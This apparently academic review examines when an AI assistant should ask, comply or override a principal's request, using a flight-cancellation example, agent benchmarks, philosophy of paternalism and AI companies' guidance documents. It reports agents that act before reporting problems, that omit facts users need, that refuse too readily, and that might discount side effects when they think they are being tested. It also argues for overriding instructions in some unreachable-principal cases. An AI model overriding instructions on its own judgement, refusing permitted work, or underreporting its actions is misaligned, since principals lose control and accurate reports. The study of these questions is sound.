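Letting a model revise its plan makes poor questioning harder to see. After up to two rejected plans, the loss for GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 0.98 to 0.62, although it had asked almost nothing. The other three models' losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.45. To make the feedback realistic, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator. After a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The main tests used a simulator adjusted to behave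 more like the people, which left out the fact in 48% of replies.

In these tasks, the operator's facts are always true, but the records are sometimes wrong. In one task, the records still list a nurse as certified for checks after the certificate has lapsed. As in the flight example when the calendar is out of date, the assistant is the one at risk of a false belief.

### Poor judgment or a badly placed threshold

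An assistant may err because it misjudges the situation or because it is too ready or too reluctant to act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these two faults separately in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. On an existing test of when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, often needlessly.

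The researchers then asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Within most model families, larger models were better at telling wise uses from unwise ones. Of the 21 models whose threshold for saying yes could be measured well, 18 had one that was too high. Adjusting the internal activity of some models changed how readily those models acted without significantly changing how well they judged the cases.

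The models were no more likely to approve a tool that would help a lot than one that would help a little. Approval was the right answer in both cases, so this does not show that the models were indifferent to the stakes. They also could not ask a question, so the result is limited evidence of how they would trade C against k.

An instruction can likewise raise the threshold for acting on clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. Zhao and colleagues told 36 older agents to ask before making a change if several records fitted the request or if a record contradicted the user. When a search displayed one matching record but gave a count of two, the instruction cut the rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But with the instruction, 16 agents acted on no more than a quarter of the requests that had only one match. Only seven acted on most of the clear requests and held back on the ambiguous ones.

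### When a false belief gets in the way

A false belief often makes no difference to what someone is doing. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when it does. In its simulated homes, a robot watches people do everyday tasks and should step in only when someone needs help. In one scene, David does not know that an apple is now in the refrigerator. The robot should wait until David looks for the apple and cannot find it, then fetch it. In other scenes, the person has an unstated goal.

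The definition of p makes the same distinction, because it counts only false beliefs that would change the request. The table shows how often some of the models intervened at the right time, held back when nobody needed help, and completed the task.

| Model | Stepped in when needed | Stayed out when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
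| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

OneThinker has a perfect score for staying out of the way because it did nothing in any scene. Most of the other high scores in that column have the same cause. A test with only sound requests would likewise give a perfect score to an assistant that always complied.

Zhang and colleagues' MindClaw system keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it is. It steps in only when the two differ and the difference is blocking someone's task. The system completed no tasks without this table, and even with it missed almost two-thirds of the occasions when someone needed help. Newer general models than those tested are now available.

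In the apple example, waiting until the false belief causes trouble is sensible because David loses only a little time. But the principal in the flight example may not discover the mistake until the seat is gone, so the assistant has to predict beforehand whether the belief will matter.

### Refusing a dangerous command

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) studies refusals with the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark. A simulated robot receives commands that may be dangerous and can comply, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. Asking halves the noise in the robot's estimate of the danger. The robots learned from rewards for safety, progress and keeping people's trust at a suitable level, and did not use language models.

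When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed a robot's options to ask a question and to offer an alternative, its rate of harmful compliance rose from 1.7% to 5.0% of risky commands. Its score for choosing which commands to refuse fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Both needless and missed refusals lower this score. Because the two options were removed together, the contribution of questions alone is unknown.

In the flight example, an assistant that can no longer ask should usually override the request instead. The simulated robot refused slightly less often when it could not ask, 13.0 times per episode instead of 14.2. This does not contradict the thresholds, because the robot's rewards also depended on trust and on how it refused, but it shows that removing questions need not make a trained system more cautious.

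Kuzmenko and Shvai also had 54 people rate robots in written scenes, such as one in which a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.8 for robots that complied, 6.1 for those that refused with concern for people's safety, and 6.2 for those that refused and offered another way. Every command in these scenes was clearly dangerous, so the ratings don't show how people react to a question or to a needless refusal, the reaction that O measures.

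### Noticing an error, mentioning it and acting on it

A model that can report a fact correctly when asked can still act on a user's false claim about it. Zhao and colleagues asked 31 older agents directly how many items a record contained, and 29 of them gave the right number at least 80% of the time. Yet when a user wrongly called the record empty, the agents that acted reliably on true claims still acted on this false one in more than a quarter of runs. An agent carrying out an instruction has to check the record without the prompt that a direct question provides.

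A stated claim that the record was empty made the agents more selective. It raised the rate of acting from 83% to 95% when the claim was true and, as described earlier, lowered it when the claim was false. On these simple tasks, the newest Claude and GPT models acted every time the claim was true and never when it was false.

An agent may also mention a problem only after it has done the harm. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe agents that cancel a flight, discover that they cannot make the replacement booking the user wanted, and then report the problem. A test based only on the final message might count this as good judgment, so Liu and colleagues also check the agent's actions. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in one older model, Qwen3.5-27B. After cancelling one of two matching records, it mentioned the other in 63% of its final messages.

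*AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop. An agent must handle both versions correctly to score, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. These scores are averages over eight reasons to stop, including missing details and broken tools, so they don't measure how often agents fail when a user has a false belief. One task does come close to testing this. The user thinks a file is the approved 2024 version of a policy, but an official register lists 2025.

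Bao and colleagues measured how often agents avoided a high-risk action until they had asked a useful question. Agents did so in only about 29% of cases when the request rested on a false premise, compared with nearly 60% when it misstated the user's goal. Under this measure, an agent that looked up the truth itself and then correctly took a high-risk action would count as unsafe because it had not asked the user.

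When a test requires only a written answer, acting well mostly means mentioning the error. The reasoning models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested often left false assumptions unchallenged, but nothing was cancelled as a result. Their failure rates are hard to compare with those of agents, because an agent can stay silent about a false claim and still do no harm by leaving the record alone.

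More reasoning can help an agent that has something to check. Zhao and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b with two matching records, of which one was displayed and the other was only counted. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time there was only one match. In the REVOIR experiments, by contrast, models asked fewer questions when they reasoned more. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues' agent could look up a record, while the REVOIR models had to realise that a question had another meaning.

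### Which predictions have been tested

The evidence is uneven, and little of it concerns false beliefs. The table leaves out programs that calculate the value of asking a question, because their designers built the predicted behaviour into them.

| Prediction | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask more as uncertainty rises | Supported, but not tested at low probabilities | Supported for the newest models with ambiguous records |
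| Ask more as errors become costlier | Supported, though the effect on instructions was small | Not tested separately |
| Uncertainty matters more when errors are costly | Clear in one of two experiments | Not tested |
| Ask less when errors can be undone | Not separated from how bad the error is | Partly supported for older models with ambiguous records |
| Ask less when questions are a greater burden | Not tested | Not tested separately |
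| Trust a "yes" less if the principal may still be mistaken | Not tested | Not tested |

The newest models may respond to any sign of uncertainty rather than to its degree, as people may have done with the cabinets. When a search displayed one reservation with a note that others might also match, the three newest models in the study by Zhao and colleagues acted in at most 14% of runs. They acted about as rarely when there was in fact only one reservation. Older agents mostly ignored the note. To find out whether a model has a sensible threshold, a test would need to state how often such searches leave out a second match, for example 1% or 20% of the time.

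Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of an undo option on 13 older agents by telling them that an action was reversible and giving them a tool to restore the record. Some agents that had held back now acted much more often. In one version of the task, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. The thresholds predict a change in this direction.

But when the search count included a second match, 12 of the agents acted in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo option made the agents more likely to act, but they often left out the information the user would need to decide whether to undo the action.

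## Fixed rules and limits on overriding

So far, an override has counted as right if it loses less on average than the other options. By that test, an assistant that cannot reach the principal should keep the Tuesday flight at p = 0.2. Many people would object that going against an instruction wrongs the person who gave it, even when the outcome is good.

### A separate cost for overriding

Suppose the meeting was on Tuesday after all, and the principal gets there because the assistant kept the seat. They may be glad and still resent that software substituted its judgement for theirs. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) argues that paternalism is wrong because one party takes over a matter that properly belongs to another, believing its own judgement is better.

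O does not cover this wrong, because the principal only incurs O when the override was a mistake. A simple way to include it is to add a cost, a, to every override. The expected loss from overriding is then a + (1 − p)O. If the assistant can ask a question that always reveals the truth, overriding is better only when

a + (1 − p)O < k,

which is impossible if a is at least k. In the flight example, k is 1, so even a small objection to being overridden removes the 90% threshold. An assistant that is 99% sure of a mistake should still ask.

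If the assistant cannot ask, it should override when p > (a + O)/(C + O). The table shows this threshold for the flight and for a case where a wrong cancellation is ten times as bad.

| a | Override above, C = 100 | Override above, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 27% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 55% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 10.9% |

At p = 0.2, the assistant should keep the flight if a is below 12 and cancel it if a is above 12. There is no market price for a, but a principal can set it indirectly. A principal who says, "If you can't reach me, only go against me if I'm probably wrong", has chosen a threshold of 50%, which implies that a is 45. If a principal says, "Use your judgement", the assistant can treat a as close to zero, since it is hard to wrong someone by doing what they authorised.

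A penalty for overriding can also give the assistant a bad reason not to ask. Suppose p is 60%, a is 20, and the assistant can only ask "Are you sure?", which reveals half of the mistakes. Keeping the flight without asking has an expected loss of 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 24, while asking and obeying the answer has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 31. The assistant could also ask and keep the flight whatever the principal replies, but overriding a request the principal has just confirmed is presumably worse than overriding an unconfirmed one. If a doubles to 40 after a "yes", this plan has an expected loss of 33.

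The assistant therefore does best not to ask, because the answer might oblige it to cancel. Most people would find this more disrespectful than either alternative. A question that mentions the calendar entry and reveals nine in ten mistakes avoids the problem, because it lowers the expected loss of asking and obeying to 7. If no such question is available, a designer may want to require the assistant to ask whenever it can.

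Giving the wrong of overriding a finite weight *a* also means that a large enough loss can outweigh it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that rights are limits on what one may do to people, rather than quantities to add up with other gains and losses. On that view, no finite *a* is correct, and the assistant should never override.

### A ban on overriding

When the assistant can ask a good question, a ban makes little difference, because it would rarely override anyway. The ban matters when the assistant cannot reach the principal. Complying instead of overriding then adds

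p(C + O) − O

to the expected loss, if a is zero. That is 12 at p = 0.2 and 56 at p = 0.6. If a wrong cancellation loses 1,000, it is 192 at p = 0.2. In the formula with a, a ban amounts to setting a at C or higher, so no single value of a reproduces it for every request.

A defender of the ban can reply that these figures are correct only if the assistant's estimates are accurate. Suppose it keeps 100 flights that it was told to cancel. Ignoring a, cancelling them all would have been better if fewer than 9.1% of those requests were mistaken. With a = 20, the threshold is 27%. The share of mistaken requests could easily be below either threshold if the assistant detects mistakes poorly, like the fact-checking model described earlier that rejected most true assumptions about cancer.

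A ban on overriding also limits the damage from a wrong model of what the principal wants. In the earlier example of a series of meetings, the assistant with such a model kept the first flight, wrongly cancelled the next two, and then overrode eight requests to keep a ticket. Those ten cancellations lost 1,000, whereas under a ban the principal would have lost only 300, from the three flights they asked to cancel. If someone else plants a false entry in the calendar, an assistant that may not override can be tricked into asking a needless question, but not into disobeying.

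These arguments for a ban are strongest when the assistant errs often or other people can exploit its errors, and weaker when it has a good record and the principal would have wanted it to step in.

A rule that forbids the assistant to override a request can still allow it to wait. If the airline will refund the ticket until noon tomorrow and the principal reads messages at breakfast, the assistant can leave the seat booked overnight and send a question. If the delay adds a loss of 2 and the question adds 1, the expected loss is 3, compared with 20 for cancelling now. But if the refund expires at midnight, waiting until breakfast has the same effect as overriding the request, and the designer has to decide whether the rule forbids that too.

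### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), a book that otherwise argues against interfering with people for their own good. Someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill thinks anyone may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and this person "does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks others should warn the person and leave the decision to them, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

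The condition about time means that an assistant may override only when it cannot ask. Mill's appeal to what the person desires matches the standard already set for judging an override.

Mill's condition about certainty is related to p because the likelihood of harm affects whether a person who knew of the danger would still have reason to go ahead. For someone stepping onto a bridge, p is the chance that they do not know about the danger, multiplied by the chance that they would turn back if they did. Suppose that 90% of walkers do not know. If the bridge is certain to collapse, perhaps 99% of them would turn back if told, so p is about 89%. If the chance of collapse is one in ten, a person hurrying to a sick relative might still cross. If only half would turn back, p is 45%. An onlooker can safely guess that a stranger does not want to fall, but not how much risk the stranger would accept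 to get across.

This makes Mill's rule much stricter than a comparison of expected losses. Suppose falling in is a loss of 10,000 and being wrongly stopped is a loss of 10. With a one-in-ten chance of collapse, the expected loss from crossing is 1,000, so the comparison favors seizing someone once p exceeds about 1%. At p = 45%, it would have an onlooker who cannot give a warning seize them. Mill allows no exception of this kind for an ordinary adult. The formula would match Mill's rule here only if a were at least 445.

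Under a literal reading of Mill's rule, the assistant in the flight example at p = 0.2 should warn the principal, and cancel the flight if it cannot warn them. But keeping the seat is easier to reverse than a fall. In *Legal Paternalism*, Joel Feinberg (1971) defended a version of Mill's position that suits this case better and is now usually called soft paternalism. Feinberg would let the state prevent someone from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially involuntary, which can include acting in ignorance, or if a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. By analogy, the assistant may hold the cancellation until it reaches the principal, but not after the principal has heard about the calendar entry and confirmed.

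Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) raises an important objection to this way of thinking. Berlin accepts that one may sometimes coerce people for their own good, but warns against claiming that their "real" self wanted it and so they were not really coerced. Anyone who reasons this way can ignore what people actually ask for. The line between ignorance and a poor choice is also easy to move. One could describe a smoker as ignorant because they do not vividly grasp the risk, or a principal who writes a message between two meetings as too absorbed to think.

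The bridge is a fairly safe example because the missing fact is specific and the walker would agree as soon as they heard it. An assistant can apply the same test afterwards by reporting each override as soon as it can and recording whether the principal endorses it. If it claims to know what principals really want and most of them disagree, the claim is probably false. This does not fully answer Berlin, since a principal who endorses an override has still been overridden. That is a reason to keep *a* above zero even for an assistant with a good record.

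### Conformal prediction

The thresholds, with or without a, need an estimate of p, and the evidence on calibration suggests that a language model's own estimate may be far off. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a set of plausible options without assuming the model's probabilities are accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that take instructions from people. If someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should act only if the set contains a single option, and otherwise ask.

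For the flight, the method would work as follows:

1. The designer collects past requests, say 99, for which they know what the person really wanted.
2. For each request, the model gives a probability to every option, here "cancel" and "keep". The score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the right option.
3. The designer chooses an error rate ε, say 10%, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With 99 requests, the cutoff is the 90th score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
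4. For a new request, the assistant keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If exactly one option remains, it acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

With this cutoff, the assistant asks when the model gives "keep" a probability of 20% and cancels when it gives 5%. An overconfident model gives low probabilities to the right option in many past cases, which raises the scores and makes the assistant ask more often. The model's probabilities therefore don't need to be accurate, and making them more accurate only reduces the number of questions.

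The method guarantees that the right option is in the set at least 90% of the time, on average over requests. If people always answer questions correctly, the robot also does the right thing at least 90% of the time. The guarantee assumes that new requests come from the same source as the old ones. Ren and colleagues extend the guarantee to multi-step plans.

This average can hide the errors that matter for false beliefs. If 3% of cancellation requests are mistaken, an assistant that always cancels is right 97% of the time. It meets a 95% target without asking any questions, but misses every mistake. A designer can avoid this by calibrating on mistaken requests separately, but guaranteeing that the assistant rules out "keep" for at most 1% of them takes at least 99 known mistakes. If 3% of requests are mistaken, finding that many means checking about 3,300 requests.

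The designer also needs records of what people would have wanted with correct information. If the records contain what people confirmed at the time, a principal who was wrong about the date and said "yes" is recorded as wanting to cancel. The guarantee then covers matching what people confirmed, including their mistakes.

Later work addresses some of these limitations. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) have the language model look up similar past cases, with explanations of the right choice, before it scores the options, which reduced needless questions. *Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), replaces the limit on the error rate with one on average loss, so it can account for the stakes. For example, a designer could require that wrong cancellations cause an average loss of at most 0.5 per request. If a wrong cancellation loses 100,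 this takes at least 199 past requests, even if the assistant made no errors on them, because the method adds one imaginary worst case to the data. The limit still applies only to the average, and the method still assumes that new requests resemble old ones.

### Worst-case rules

Minimax regret does not use probabilities. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been, and the rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the flight, the largest regret is 100 for cancelling, 10 for keeping the seat and 1 for asking a question that always works. Under this rule, the assistant should always ask, or keep the flight if it cannot ask, even if p is one in a million.

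Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) use this rule to choose questions in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored MDPs*. Their agent has a task and knows that it is allowed to change some features of its surroundings and must leave others alone. It treats any feature the user has not mentioned as off limits unless it gets permission, and it chooses a limited set of questions that minimizes its worst-case regret. If its model of its own effects is right and the user answers correctly, the agent is guaranteed never to change a feature without permission.

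When answers may be wrong, the result depends on what the worst case includes. If it includes a mistaken "yes", asking and obeying can lose 101, and asking but keeping the flight anyway can lose 11. Keeping the flight without asking can lose only 10, so an assistant following the rule never asks. If the designer instead trusts an estimate of q and takes the worst case only over whether the request is mistaken, asking and obeying has an expected loss of at most 1 + 100(1 − q), which is below 10 only if q is above 91%. A rule that seems cautious can therefore lead an assistant to override people without consulting them.

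A compromise is to set a range for p and pick the action whose highest expected loss within that range is lowest. If p is between 0.2% and 3%, cancelling loses at most 3 on average, keeping the flight almost 10, and asking 1. The assistant therefore asks when possible and otherwise cancels. This rule uses what the designer knows about p, which the pure worst-case rule ignores, but its guarantee fails if the true value lies outside the range.

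### Asking in order to avoid irreparable errors

Most algorithms that learn by trial and error rely on being able to recover from errors. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent whose errors may be irreparable. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds, which is the product of its chances in the individual rounds. A 0.1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but aims to do so in a shrinking share of rounds.

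Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They then give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn and a good action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The algorithm asks when none of the mentor's earlier answers recommended the action it is considering in a similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero, and so does its total shortfall against the mentor.

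For a travel assistant, this suggests asking about the first cancellation of an unfamiliar kind, and asking less as precedents accumulate. But the result guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor is a principal who has the wrong day, the assistant would learn to cancel the flight. The result helps with false beliefs only if the mentor has the facts, for example because the assistant asks the organiser about the date or shows the principal the calendar entry first.

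### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies mostly give their models written guidance instead of numerical thresholds. OpenAI publishes its guidance as the *Model Spec*. The 2025 version gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands a request to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. The October 2026 revision covers in more detail the case where users might want something else on reflection.

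Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the main passage, in which OpenAI says it wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these when appropriate. But GPT should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as "a decision the user has already made", because that risks paternalism. Mowshowitz also reports that GPT should check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection. If the principal can answer, this rules out silently keeping the flight even at p = 99%, which implies that a is at least k.

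The stakes affect when GPT should ask. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), GPT should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The thresholds lead to the same policy. If a €2,000 payment would be lost for good and asking takes €1 worth of the user's time, the agent should ask once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.05%.

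OpenAI gives less guidance for cases where the agent can't get an answer. KIberblick reports that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If this rule covers the flight, GPT should cancel at p = 0.2, and a must be at least 12. If "never" applies no matter how sure GPT is, a must be at least 100. Arguably, the rule doesn't apply, because the calendar entry is evidence about a date, not a preference. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. The invoice example supports this complaint, since the warning is strong and the user is available.

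Two other changes affect *a* and *C*. OpenAI now lets users waive the principle that GPT should control and communicate side effects, which fits the idea that a principal can lower *a* by giving permission in advance. It also wants GPT to treat side effects as real even if a task looks like a test. Without this rule, an agent that thought there was a 90% chance it was in a simulation could reduce *C* from 100 to 10, and would then cancel without asking at any *p* up to 10% instead of 1%.

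OpenAI's reasons for limiting the model's discretion partly concern OpenAI's own power. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions at very large scale. This argument has less force against correcting a date, where the standard is the user's own aim. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, but the cancellation is explicit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours telling the principal. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully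 match it yet.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but need not fix them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's decision. In the flight example, an assistant following this guidance would mention the calendar entry and cancel if the principal still wants to.

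The constitution's advice on long tasks is close to the cost thresholds. Stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Asking while working lowers k, and making choices clear and reversible lowers the expected loss from a wrong action. Claude should take special care with destructive actions, and a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. An assistant rearranging a trip could look up new flights without asking, but should stop before it cancels the original flight.

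Askell and Carlsmith also distinguish between declining a request and replacing it with something else. Claude may decline openly, but it should not do something other than what the user requested unless the user asks for it. In the calculations for the flight, leaving the seat booked and changing the ticket to Wednesday are both overrides. Under the constitution, Claude may leave the seat booked if it tells the principal, but it needs permission to change the ticket. This suggests that the value of a should be low for an open refusal and much higher for an unrequested substitute.

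Microsoft's draft code is the least developed of the three in practice, since the company has not yet trained models on it. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to keep people in control and to guide models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If company policy required a manager's approval for cancellations, the assistant would have to leave the flight booked until the manager approved, even if a refund worth 60 expired in the meantime. In effect, Microsoft treats breaking a rule as worse than any loss from an unfinished task.

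The ranking of human control above task completion is harder to apply when no rule forbids the task and the only doubt is whether the principal has the right day. Leaving the task undone keeps the flight against the principal's instruction, but completing it may give up a seat they need. To keep the principal in control, the assistant would then have to reach them, and the ranking does not settle what it should do if it cannot.
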